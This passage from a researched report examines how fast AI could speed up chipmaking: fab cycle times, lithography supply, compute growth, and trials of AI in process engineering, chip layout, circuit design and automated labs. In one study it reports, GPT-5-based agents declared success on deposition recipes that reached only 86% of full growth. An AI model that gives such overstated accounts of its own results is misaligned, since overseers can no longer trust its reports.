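A fab can also speed up particular wafers, called hot lots, by moving them to the front of every queue. A hot lot still has to wait for each machine to finish its current job. In the 90% case, if every job at a machine takes the same time, these waits add about 14 days, so the hot lot takes 44 days instead of 98. With 70 layers, that is 0.6 days per layer instead of 1.4. But every hot lot delays the other wafers, so a fab can speed up a few test chips this way but not an order for a million chips.

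Wafers also spend part of their processing time waiting for others in the same carrier. A carrier holds up to 25 wafers, and many machines process them one at a time. If a step takes two minutes per wafer, a full carrier spends 50 minutes at the machine. A thousand such steps would take 35 days with full carriers and about a day and a half with a single wafer. The real saving would be smaller, because furnaces heat many wafers together for hours and a machine may need adjusting between jobs. Still, the physical minimum for one wafer is probably far below the usual three months. Rapidus, a Japanese chipmaker founded in 2022, plans to process all its wafers one at a time, partly to finish them sooner.

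Cycle time is therefore not an entirely fixed limit on experiments, since a company that wanted faster feedback on new designs could pay to keep a fab half empty and run small lots. But the present shortage encourages fabs to put output ahead of speed. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) expect TSMC to run its 3-nanometre lines above 100% of nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, and report that it is sending wafers to other fabs for some layers. Both measures raise output, but they probably make each wafer take longer.

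### From finished design to large deployment

Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI processor is fabricated about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. These figures mark roughly when a chip uses each factory's capacity, not exactly when each step starts and ends. A chip takes roughly five to seven months to go from bare silicon to shipment. The estimate is about 21 to 24 weeks if the 16 weeks are counted from the middle of the wafer's time in the fab, and 26 to 31 weeks if they are counted from the end.

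NVIDIA's latest AI chip, Rubin, shows how this fits into a full product cycle. NVIDIA announced the name in June 2024 and said in August 2025 that it had sent the designs to TSMC. In January 2026 it announced that Rubin was in "full production", and it has repeated this since, but customers did not have the chips yet. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its fiscal quarter in July and had only recently started shipping as of October. Dylan Patel expects very high volumes in 2027.

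The table combines these dates with the cycle times above, so the boundaries between the middle stages are estimates.

| Stage | When | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Until mid-2025 | Thought, simulation and checking |
| Test chips | Mid-2025 to end of 2025 | Processing and queues in the fab, then testing |
| First production wafers | About January to April 2026 | Processing and queues |
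| Packaging and assembly | About April to August 2026 | Packaging, tests, and waiting for other parts |
| First deliveries | About August to October 2026 | Shipping and installation |
| Large deployment | Mostly 2027 | More production, then installation |

The gap between "full production" and the first deliveries is seven to nine months, slightly longer than the five to seven months a chip should need, which is plausible for a new product. The first deliveries came about a year after the design was finished, and large-scale deployment takes at least several months more. An AI that could design a chip like Rubin in an afternoon would still have to wait about a year for the first deliveries, unless it also found a way to shorten the later stages.

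A better chip designer would need fewer corrections to its designs, and each one it avoided would save weeks or months. Blackwell, the chip before Rubin, had a design fault that lowered its yield, and NVIDIA had to change a mask in 2024. A correction like this can require another run through the fab. To limit the delay, chipmakers often stop some wafers partway, before the upper wiring layers are added. If the fault is in the wiring, they can finish those wafers with corrected masks, but if it is in the transistors, they have to start again.

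Once production is running, volume grows quickly. Blackwell sales began in earnest around the end of 2024, and a year later NVIDIA had sold about 3.4 million Blackwell chips in 48,000 racks, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). According to Dylan Patel, data centres take less than a year to build, and Amazon has done it in eight months. Companies can build them while the fab makes the chips, so construction adds little to the total time if they start early enough.

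### New fabs and new processes

Fabs take longer to build than data centres. Dylan Patel gives two to three years for construction, but the time from the start of building to volume production has varied more than that:

| Fab | Building began | Volume production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Tainan, Taiwan (5 nm) | January 2018 | Second quarter of 2020 | Just over 2 years |
| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan (12 to 28 nm) | April 2022 | December 2024 | 2 years 8 months |
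| TSMC, Arizona, United States (4 nm) | April 2021 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | About 3½ years |
| Intel, Leixlip, Ireland (Intel 4) | 2019 | September 2023 | About 4 years |

Four fabs are too few for reliable national averages, but the reasons for the differences are informative. In Tainan, TSMC was building near its existing fabs, with contractors who had built fabs many times. In Kumamoto, crews worked around the clock, and the fab uses older processes that TSMC already knew well. In Arizona, TSMC blamed a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and later the number of permits as well. In Ireland, construction overlapped with the pandemic, and Intel's new manufacturing process was about a year late.

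Weak demand can cause much longer delays. Intel broke ground on two fabs in Ohio in September 2022 and planned to open them in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed the opening to 2030 or 2031 to avoid spending the money before customers needed the chips.

Permits, missing skills and caution about spending explain most of why some factories take four years rather than two. AI could help with permits and skills, and a clear shortage of chips makes companies less cautious about spending. The fastest case still took more than two years, even with an experienced company and workforce. The work includes pouring foundations, making the air clean enough, installing hundreds of machines and then adjusting the process until the yield is acceptable. Whether robots could do this much faster is a separate question from whether AI could plan it better.

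The interval between TSMC's new manufacturing processes has grown from about two years to about three. The company began volume production at 7 nanometres in April 2018, 5 nanometres in the second quarter of 2020, 3 nanometres at the end of 2022 and 2 nanometres in late 2025. TSMC develops several processes at once, so each one takes longer to develop than the interval between them.

Makers of AI chips then wait before using a new process. Phone and laptop chips were the first made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, whose original version had yield problems, according to Chiam and colleagues. Most AI chips are moving to it only in 2026. Nvidia's Rubin will reach customers in quantity about four years after the process entered production. At present, each cycle of a feedback loop that depends on a new process therefore takes several years.

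Chip designs change faster than the processes used to make them. NVIDIA's last three main designs, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, came out about two years apart, and the first two use closely related versions of one TSMC process. The large improvement from Hopper to Blackwell therefore needed no major new process. Some of it came from using more silicon, since Blackwell joins two large processor dies where Hopper has one. This helps customers, but making the same number of chips takes more wafers.

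### Lithography machines in late 2026

ASML's customers want more machines than it plans to make. In April, ASML (2026) said that demand for chips was outpacing supply and that its customers were speeding up their expansion plans. In July, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at about 65 standard EUV machines and about 130 of the immersion DUV machines that print less detailed layers. It planned to increase both by 30% in 2027 and was investigating another 30% increase for 2028. These increases would bring EUV capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 105 to 110 in 2028, depending on whether the second 30% is measured from 2026 or 2027 capacity.

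By October, ASML had announced that its planned capacity would fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 and that it was looking into a further expansion, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*. Customers are already discussing orders for 2029 and 2030, according to Radar Digital's *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (2026). These discussions are weaker evidence of demand than orders, and in a shortage customers often ask for more than they need to keep their place in the queue.

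Money doesn't limit the supply of EUV machines in the short run. Dylan Patel calculates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about two million EUV exposures, which would occupy three and a half machines for a year. Those machines cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion, so buyers could pay several times as much for the machines with little effect on the total cost.

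ASML can't make EUV machines quickly. It depends on thousands of suppliers, many of which would have to expand together. Dylan Patel thinks ZEISS probably has fewer than a thousand people working on the EUV optics, all of them highly specialised. ASML also builds each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, ships it, and reassembles and tests it at the customer's fab, which takes many months.

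Chip companies' caution has also contributed to the shortage. Dylan Patel argues that they remember past slumps and don't believe the AI companies' forecasts, so each supplier plans for somewhat less than its customers request. TSMC's record supports him. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't exceed its earlier peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues. Part of today's shortage therefore comes from decisions TSMC could have made differently two or three years ago.

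ASML's plans have also changed faster than its critics expected. In March, Dylan Patel predicted about 80 EUV machines in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by the end of the decade, even with very aggressive expansion. If ASML carries out its July plan, it will pass 100 in 2028. This is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of forecasts that assume a fixed ceiling on machines, although even the new plan is only 30% growth a year.

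The total stock of EUV machines matters more than one year's output, because chipmakers use them for a decade or more. Dylan Patel puts the stock at 250 to 300 in early 2026 and expects about 700 by the end of the decade. If all of them made AI chips, they could supply about 200 gigawatts a year. The energy consultancy Enverus forecasts only 25 gigawatts in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Most of the difference comes from AI's share of EUV exposures, which Enverus expects to be about 30% in 2030. That share would reduce Patel's figure to 60 gigawatts.

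The low end of Enverus's range may already be out of date. Dylan Patel says about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity will come online in the United States alone in 2026, but that figure includes power for cooling and other equipment as well as for the chips.

### Packaging, memory and power

A bottleneck can ease quickly when the work is comparatively simple, as it is in packaging. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's advanced packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025. Chiam and colleagues now describe packaging as tight but easing, and note that TSMC has little reason to add more capacity than its supply of processor wafers can fill. Other companies can also take some of the work. Enverus still calls packaging the main near-term bottleneck, which fits the records for 2024 better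 than those for 2026.

Memory production is harder to expand because it needs its own fabs. Each AI processor sits beside stacks of fast memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that the four leading American designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI reports that memory rose from 52% of these companies' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025.

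Memory companies can convert some lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but they lose a lot of capacity. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary memory, and that this could approach four times with the latest kind. They calculate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would release ordinary memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. If the same wafers made HBM instead, they would supply only about a quarter of that demand. Chiam and colleagues consider a fall in device sales of 10 to 15% more likely.

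Power limits how soon companies can switch on their chips. It was one of the main constraints earlier in the boom, but Chiam and colleagues now consider the chip shortage more serious. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Dylan Patel says Google is already paying deposits on gas turbines for 2028 and 2029, which suggests power could become the limit again if chip production grew faster. He thinks power has a shorter lead time than chips, because a company can add generators at the site instead of waiting for the grid.

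### How computing grows while tools are scarce

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs of this aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the total computing power of all AI chips rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Each unit of computing power therefore supported almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before, mainly because of newer chips. An agent often has to read a long record of its earlier work before it produces each word, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI doesn't expect capacity to keep growing this fast.

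The 4.6-fold figure may matter more for recursive self-improvement, because it roughly determines how many AI researchers of a given size the world's chips could run. Better software would increase that number. But these researchers also need chips for experiments, and training a model depends more on arithmetic. Other users also compete for the chips. In May, Epoch AI estimated that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year, though it considered this very uncertain.

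Growth of 2.5-fold a year is surprising when the stock of EUV machines is growing by only about a quarter. Something other than additional machines must account for the remaining factor of two each year.

Better chips account for only part of the growth in AI computing power. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful, and the rest of the increase came from shipping more chips. The split is similar over a longer period. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months and their cost every 13 months. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 1.3-fold a year, and larger budgets accounted for roughly 70% of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

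Chips can keep improving for a long time if Forethought's estimate of the physical limits is roughly right, but some recent methods of improving them can't continue that long. For example, chips now do much of their arithmetic with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so each operation needs fewer resources, but numbers can't get much shorter than 4 bits.

A second source is wafers that used to go into other products. In 2024 and 2025, AI chip designers could get more of the most advanced processor wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which leaves little more to take after that. They count 437,000 wafers for smartphones in 2026. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 such wafers, so converting all of them would supply enough chips for about eight gigawatts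 a year, if there were enough memory.

Budgets may stop growing before chip designs stop improving. Epoch AI found that the four leading chip designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. It also reports that total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Two more doublings would bring it to $4 trillion, more than a tenth of the US economy. In June, Epoch AI projected that the capital spending of five large cloud companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. These companies can borrow or sell shares for a while, but AI would have to bring in far more money than it does now for spending to keep growing at this rate.

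By a rough calculation, the present pace of 2.5-fold annual growth could last until around 2029. Enverus estimates that AI used 20 to 25% of all EUV exposures in 2025. If the stock of EUV machines grows by 25% a year and the computing power from each exposure grows 1.3-fold a year, AI's share of exposures would have to rise about 1.5-fold a year to sustain that pace. The share would reach 100% in about three and a half years. Growth would then fall to about 1.6-fold a year, a doubling every 17 months.

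The date of the slowdown is sensitive to the assumptions. Faster EUV machines would postpone it, as would chips that provided more computing per exposure. If computing per exposure doubled every year, AI's share would hardly need to rise. A shortage of memory or money could bring the slowdown forward.

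## Trials of AI in chip design and process engineering

Better circuits and manufacturing recipes can add computing power without more lithography machines. Researchers and companies have tried AI at most stages of this work, and the most carefully controlled trial was on etching.

### The search for an etching recipe

An etching machine uses a plasma, an electrically charged gas, to cut holes into the films on a wafer. Engineers have to find the pressures, powers, gas flows and temperatures that give each hole the right shape. There may be trillions of combinations, and each test costs more than $1,000, so engineers typically test about a hundred.

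*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (2023), by Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues at Lam Research, a maker of etching machines, turned this search into a game. Players chose 11 settings to etch a deep, narrow hole, and a simulator calibrated with real data returned six measurements and a picture of the result. Each recipe cost $1,000 of pretend money, plus $1,000 per batch. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target, so reaching it by random guessing would have cost more than $30 million on average.

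Three senior and three junior process engineers played. They usually changed one or two settings at a time and tested an average of four recipes per batch. The best engineer met the target for $105,000. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress.

Kanarik and colleagues compared the engineers with three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. Each version made 100 attempts, starting with 32 random recipes and no prior information about etching. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. One of the losing attempts was allowed to continue, and it met the target at a cost of $739,000.

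The engineers improved quickly at first but then struggled to get all six measurements right at once. Kanarik and colleagues therefore had the best engineer start the search and narrow the range of settings before handing over to an algorithm. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost fell to $52,000. Handing over too early gave the algorithm too little guidance, while waiting too long spent money on tests that did not help it.

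This halved the cost of the search, but it may not have saved any time. The algorithms tested one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each, while the engineers' batches averaged four recipes and $5,000. At that rate, the best engineer's $105,000 would pay for 21 batches. If the engineer spent $20,000 before the handover, the combined search would take four batches from the engineer and 16 from the algorithm. The number of recipes would fall from 84 to 32, but the number of batches would fall only from 21 to 20. An algorithm that chose several recipes at once might save both money and time.

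Another limit of the game is that its virtual wafers varied much less than real wafers and machines do. Kanarik and colleagues also found the best handover point by trying several, and they don't yet know how to identify it in advance. But the algorithms couldn't use the pictures and had no prior information about plasma, so an AI with more information could probably do better than the trial suggests.

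Language models already know a lot about chipmaking. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) tested agents based on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on a simulated reactor for atomic layer deposition, which builds a film by exposing a wafer to two gases in turn. Each gas stops reacting once it has covered the surface, so the agents had to find exposures just long enough for nearly full coverage. They reported success in 199 of 200 runs. Depending on the process and the starting point, they needed an average of 5 to 26 samples, in two to eight rounds.

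Some of those reports were too optimistic. In one slow process, GPT-5 started from short exposures and used 18 samples on average, but its final recipes gave only 86% of full growth. When it started from exposures ten times as long, it reached 99% with eight samples, so a good first guess still mattered a great deal. The problem was also much easier than Lam's because it had two settings instead of 11, though both models are now outdated.

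There is less evidence from real materials. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, an algorithm optimised four settings for growing films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor. A person then followed rules drawn from the algorithm's experiments and nearly matched its best result after 58 runs. The algorithm went first and the person second, the reverse of the order that worked best at Lam. The result suggests that what an algorithm learns can carry over to other people and perhaps to other machines.

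*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) applies another method to plasma etching. The reported etch depth is 2,256 nanometres, just inside the target range of 2,250 to 2,750. A real factory would want a larger margin, because small variations between wafers could push some holes below the minimum.

### Computational lithography

Calculation has already replaced most trial exposures in working out how to deform a mask so that it prints the right pattern. Engineers could print a wafer, measure the errors, make a new mask and try again, but a leading chip has far too many features for that. Computational lithography does these trials in software:

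1. An optical model calculates the image that the mask will project onto the resist.
2. A resist model predicts which parts of the resist will wash away, and sometimes an etching model predicts the final shape in the film.
3. The software compares the predicted edges with the intended ones.
4. It moves the edges on the mask and repeats the calculation until the errors are small enough.

Suppose a line should be 40 nanometres wide but the model predicts 34. The software widens the line on the mask by the equivalent of 6 nanometres on the wafer. The predicted line grows by 8, to 42, because the printed width changes faster than the mask. The software then narrows the line on the mask by 1.5 nanometres, on the same scale, which brings the prediction to 40. It makes both corrections without anyone making a mask or exposing a wafer.

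This works well because the equations for light are known and a computer can solve them accurately enough. Resist chemistry and etching are harder to derive from first principles, so engineers fit those parts of the model to measurements. They print a test mask with lines and holes of many widths and spacings, vary the focus and the amount of light, and measure the results with an electron microscope. The fitted model can then predict patterns that nobody has printed, much as AlphaFold predicts protein structures that nobody has measured. A new resist or etching process needs new measurements, and the model may be wrong about patterns that differ too much from those on the test mask.

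Engineers must also write a recipe for how the software corrects each layer, and they often add special rules after finding patterns that print badly. *VPEvolve* (2026) gives this work to a language model, which reads process manuals, examines the layout around each error and edits the recipe. The model can run a commercial correction tool ten times for each case. The test cases come from a generic 45-nanometre design kit for teaching and research, so the trial doesn't show how many real exposures the model would save in a leading factory.

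AI can also speed up the calculations themselves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a "multi-fold" speed-up of the lithography software at Substrate, the startup that wants to print chips with X-rays. Substrate can use the extra speed to run larger simulations, which may help it build better machines, but it still has to make the machines work.

### Chip layout and the AlphaChip dispute

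Before engineers prepare a mask, they have to decide where each part of the circuit goes. A chip consists of dozens of blocks, and each block may contain millions of tiny logic gates and hundreds of large components called macros, which are mostly memory. A poor arrangement needs longer wires, which waste power and delay signals.

Google's AlphaChip learns to arrange macros by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a numerical reward. It places the macros one at a time on a grid, and other software then places groups of logic gates around them. AlphaChip receives a better reward when this cost is lower:

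cost = wire length + ½ · density + ½ · congestion

Density measures how tightly the components are packed, and congestion measures how many wires have to run through the same space. These estimates are much quicker to calculate than the finished chip's power use and speed.

Mirhoseini et al. (2021) reported in *Nature* that AlphaChip produced chip layouts in under six hours, while human experts took months. An earlier post, Google Research's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the human time as several weeks. Google then used AlphaChip to lay out parts of its own AI chips, called TPUs. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, AlphaChip arranged 10 blocks of the TPU v5e with 3.2% less wire than human experts used, and 25 blocks of the later Trillium chip with 6.2% less.

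Outside researchers have not been able to confirm that AlphaChip has a general advantage. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, compared it with human experts and several other programs, one of which uses simulated annealing, an older method that makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs.

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Google's reply to the first version of this comparison, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) pointed out that the critics had not trained AlphaChip on other blocks beforehand, which removed its main advantage. When laying out one processor, AlphaChip needed 48 hours without this training to approach the results it got in six hours with it. The critics had also used 26 parallel processes to gather experience instead of 512, stopped some training runs too early, and tested older manufacturing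 technologies. Goldie and colleagues added that *Nature* had investigated the original paper and upheld it.

Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work with Google's own pre-trained model, 256 parallel processes, twice the suggested amount of training and new 7-nanometre test circuits. They tested three circuits in three technologies, which gave nine cases:

- Simulated annealing used less wire than AlphaChip in seven cases, though AlphaChip's layouts had better overall timing in six.
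- A commercial program from Cadence used roughly 9 to 34% less wire than AlphaChip in all nine. It took less than two hours per layout, while AlphaChip took 36 to 113 hours on hardware slower than Google's.
- Human experts mostly beat AlphaChip on the two larger circuits, and they needed less than 12 hours for each layout.

Goldie and colleagues had argued that comparing AlphaChip with commercial software released years later was unfair, but even the 2019 version of the Cadence program used about 13% less wire than AlphaChip on one 7-nanometre circuit. In a blind internal study at Google in 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program by 13 to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. Software licences prevent Google from publishing the details. Communications of the ACM asked Google for benchmarks and didn't get any.

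Cheng and colleagues also found that AlphaChip's reward poorly predicts a chip's final timing. They ranked 30 good layouts of one circuit by reward and by final results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the rankings' agreement was 0.40 for wire length but less than 0.1 for the timing measures. AlphaChip can therefore improve its reward considerably without making the finished chip faster.

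Both sides may be right about the circuits they tested. AlphaChip may do better on new TPU blocks, after training on similar ones, than on public circuits. Google's long use of it is some evidence that it works, because a bad layout in a TPU would be expensive. But the public evidence doesn't show that it saves months. Commercial programs already produce comparable or better layouts in hours, so AlphaChip is more likely to reduce Google's wire length by a few per cent than to make the design period much shorter.

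### AI agents that write circuits

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog, which resemble programming languages. AI that writes good software can therefore also write circuits and test them in simulation, without waiting for a factory to make them.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that uses language models to propose changes to code and automatic tests to score them. In an early success, it removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google put the change into an upcoming TPU after checking that the circuit still worked. Google didn't say how much power or area this saved. By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next TPUs. The system had also improved the rules for what a cache, a small fast memory, should keep, doing in two days what had previously taken months.

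AlphaEvolve also sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, that part probably accounted for only about 5% of the training time. The gain was small, but Google could use it immediately, whereas it had to wait for a new chip before using the improved circuit.

More recent systems design whole processors. In August 2026, Architect Labs announced that its AI had designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in less than two weeks, from a specification written by two people. Verification, which checks that a circuit meets its specification, usually takes a large share of the design effort. A Chinese report on the announcement, 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, says that tests covered more than 95% of the code and functions in every module.

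Redwood so far runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after it leaves the factory, and has not yet been manufactured as its own chip. Architect Labs projects from measurements on the FPGA that a manufactured version would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. Architect Labs' AI can rebuild and recheck the design within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except for tests of the whole chip, which take longer because existing design software is slow. Faster computers or better software could reduce this bottleneck in the design stage.

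In November 2026, Frostbite, another processor designed by AI agents, did 4.59 times as much work per watt in simulations as a simple conventional processor, according to *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026). People chose the 25 test programs, and the agents could use ten of them to tune the design (TechSpot, *AI agents design new CPU architecture*, 2026). On the other 15, Frostbite did 3.83 times as much work per watt. If 4.59 is the average over all 25, the figure for the ten tuning programs was about six. The agents had therefore partly fitted the processor to the tuning programs, but most of the gain carried over to the other 15.

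Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence to develop AI that designs chips for better AI. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* announces the release of a general-purpose version of the language model behind the company's design platform. The model scored 80.5 on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of coding agents. That is a good result for its size, but the test doesn't measure how well or how quickly the company can design a chip.

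Independent tests of such agents are becoming available. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites new benchmarks for writing Verilog, verifying designs and repairing real hardware bugs, and commercial agents from the design-software companies Cadence and Siemens. Until chipmakers manufacture more of these designs, the strongest evidence will come from circuits that work in simulation or on an FPGA.

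### Effect on the time from design to chip

NVIDIA's Rubin took about a year after its design to reach its first customers. If AI cut a chip's design time from a year to two weeks, the time Redwood's design took, and the year after design stayed the same, the whole cycle would be about 1.9 times as fast. This estimate is optimistic because Redwood is much smaller than Rubin, and its two weeks started from a finished specification and didn't include preparing the design for the factory.

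Speeding up mask preparation saves less time. If the calculations take two weeks and AI makes them five times as fast, the chip arrives 11 days sooner. Better verification could save more, because an error in a finished chip can mean fabricating a corrected version. If half of all designs need one correction that takes four months, corrections add an average of two months per design. If only a tenth needed one, the average would fall by about seven weeks.

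A better search for etching recipes would help engineers develop a new manufacturing process, which takes years, but it wouldn't shorten this cycle for a chip that used an existing process. A chip needs hundreds of process steps, nearly half of which use plasma, but engineers can work on many recipes at the same time. Halving the cost of each search would therefore save a lot of money and test equipment, but the time saved would depend on the slowest recipes and on how well all the steps work together.

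Engineers can test a new chip design on FPGAs without waiting for a fab. AI models running on Redwood have already found improvements to Redwood's own timing and software, a small working example of the hardware loop. Engineers could repeat this cycle every few days and send only the best design to the fab. But an FPGA runs much more slowly than a dedicated chip, at 250 megahertz in Redwood's case, and a design as large as Rubin would need many of them. Engineers also can't learn from an FPGA how many of the manufactured chips will work or how quickly they will wear out.

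## Trials of automated laboratories

Engineers can try out a circuit on an FPGA, but to learn how a new material or chemical process behaves, someone usually has to make a sample and test it. A self-driving lab is a laboratory in which software chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. Suppose the goal is to find the ingredients and temperature that give the brightest dye. The lab repeats five steps:

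1. Software chooses the next mixture and temperature, usually by Bayesian optimisation, as in Lam Research's etching trial. It tries some settings because they look promising and others because it knows little about them.
2. Robots measure out the ingredients and mix them.
3. The mixture reacts in a heated chamber for as long as the chemistry requires.
4. An instrument measures the brightness of the dye.
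5. The software adds the result to its statistical model and returns to the first step.

Older automated laboratories already used robots for the middle steps. Canty, Bennett and colleagues write in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that a self-driving lab differs mainly in how it selects and adapts its experiments. Its advantage over older laboratories therefore depends on how many experiments its better choices save.

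### Acceleration and enhancement factors

Two ratios measure the benefit of choosing experiments well. The acceleration factor compares how many experiments two methods need to reach the same result:

acceleration factor = experiments with the reference method / experiments with the new method

The enhancement factor compares the best results the two methods have found after the same number of experiments:

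enhancement factor = best result with the new method / best result with the reference method

If random choices take 60 experiments to find a dye with a brightness of 90 and an algorithm takes 10, the acceleration factor is 6. If the best randomly chosen dye after 10 experiments has a brightness of 75, the enhancement factor at that point is 90/75, or 1.2.

The enhancement factor reflects the problem more than the algorithm. If a typical mixture has a brightness of 60 and the best possible one has 90, no method can score above 1.5. The acceleration factor has no such limit, so it is the better measure of speed.

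*Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. The acceleration factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. They tended to be larger in problems with more variables, where random experiments are spread more thinly. The enhancement factor peaked after about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then declined, because random sampling gradually catches up.

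A factor of 6 is usually measured against random sampling, a method few chemists would use. Random sampling has an even chance of finding a setting in the best 1% within 69 experiments. An algorithm with a factor of 6 would need about 12 experiments for the same chance, but an expert might also need far fewer than 69.

Only two of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list come from comparisons involving people, and both are 1.3. In one, an algorithm found the best temperature for a reaction in 10 trials, while human experts needed 13 or 14. The other compares a person with random search, so it doesn't test an algorithm's choices.

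A larger comparison, with ten variables, tested an algorithm against 50 expert chemists. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. The algorithm was ahead on average by the 15th experiment, and within 50 experiments it had found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. People also had the advantage early in the search at Lam Research, where it lasted much longer.

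Most benchmarks also replay old data. For 19 of the 33 factors, the algorithm searched a table of earlier results, so it could choose only settings that someone had already tested. For seven more, it searched a simulation or other computer model. The other seven factors come from new physical experiments. Their median is 18, so replaying old data doesn't obviously exaggerate the benefit, but the sample is small and none of the seven used a human expert as the reference.

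The result also depends on the target researchers choose. One laboratory searched for the toughest shape for a printed plastic structure. Its algorithm's acceleration factor was 18 when the target was the best structure from a grid search, and 56 when the target was the algorithm's own best result.

### From experiments to days

The acceleration factor counts experiments but not the time they take. *Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes dividing the information gained by the time, money and materials used. This measure would also credit a failed experiment that rules something out.

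Suppose each experiment takes 25 hours, one for planning and 24 for physical work, and a random search needs 60 experiments. Run one after another, they take 62.5 days. A search with an acceleration factor of 6 needs only 10 experiments, which take 10.4 days. Instantaneous planning would then save only another 10 hours, consistent with Amdahl's law. If the physical work took six minutes instead of 24 hours, planning would account for over 90% of the time, and faster planning would shorten the search a great deal.

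Running experiments in parallel changes the comparison between random experiments and those chosen by an algorithm. Random experiments don't depend on earlier results, so a lab with enough machines can run them all at once. An algorithm uses the results of each round to choose the next, so it will probably need more experiments in total if it has to choose five at a time instead of one. The table uses an assumed total of 20 instead of 10.

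| Machines | Random search | Algorithm | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 rounds, 62.5 days | 10 rounds, 10.4 days | 6-fold |
| 5 | 12 rounds, 12.5 days | 4 rounds, 4.2 days | 3-fold |
| 60 | 1 round, 25 hours | 1 round, 25 hours | None |

With 60 machines, random search finishes ten times sooner than the algorithm with one. The algorithm still saves materials and equipment, but it saves time only if the lab can't run all the experiments at once. An acceleration factor measured by running one experiment at a time therefore overstates the time saved in a lab with many machines.

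Slow measurements cause a similar problem. Canty and colleagues note that some measurements take seconds but others, such as testing how long a material stays stable in air, can take years. The software may have to choose several rounds of experiments before the first result arrives. It can use a faster measurement or a simulation as a stand-in, but the lab has to keep checking the stand-in against real results.

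### Berkeley's A-Lab

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory makes inorganic powders, such as oxides and phosphates. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it a list of compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable or nearly so. According to the corrected paper, the lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days and made 36 of the 57 compounds.

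Robots mix the powders, dry them and load up to eight samples into each of four furnaces. A furnace takes more than two hours to reach 300 °C, so that ingredients that would otherwise evaporate have time to react. It then heats the samples further and holds the final temperature for four hours. After the samples cool, a robot grinds each one and puts it in an X-ray instrument, which scans it for eight minutes. The scans for all 353 recipes add up to 47 hours, about 12% of the 17 days, so measurement wasn't the bottleneck. Heating is a more likely one, because each batch takes more than six hours, plus cooling time.

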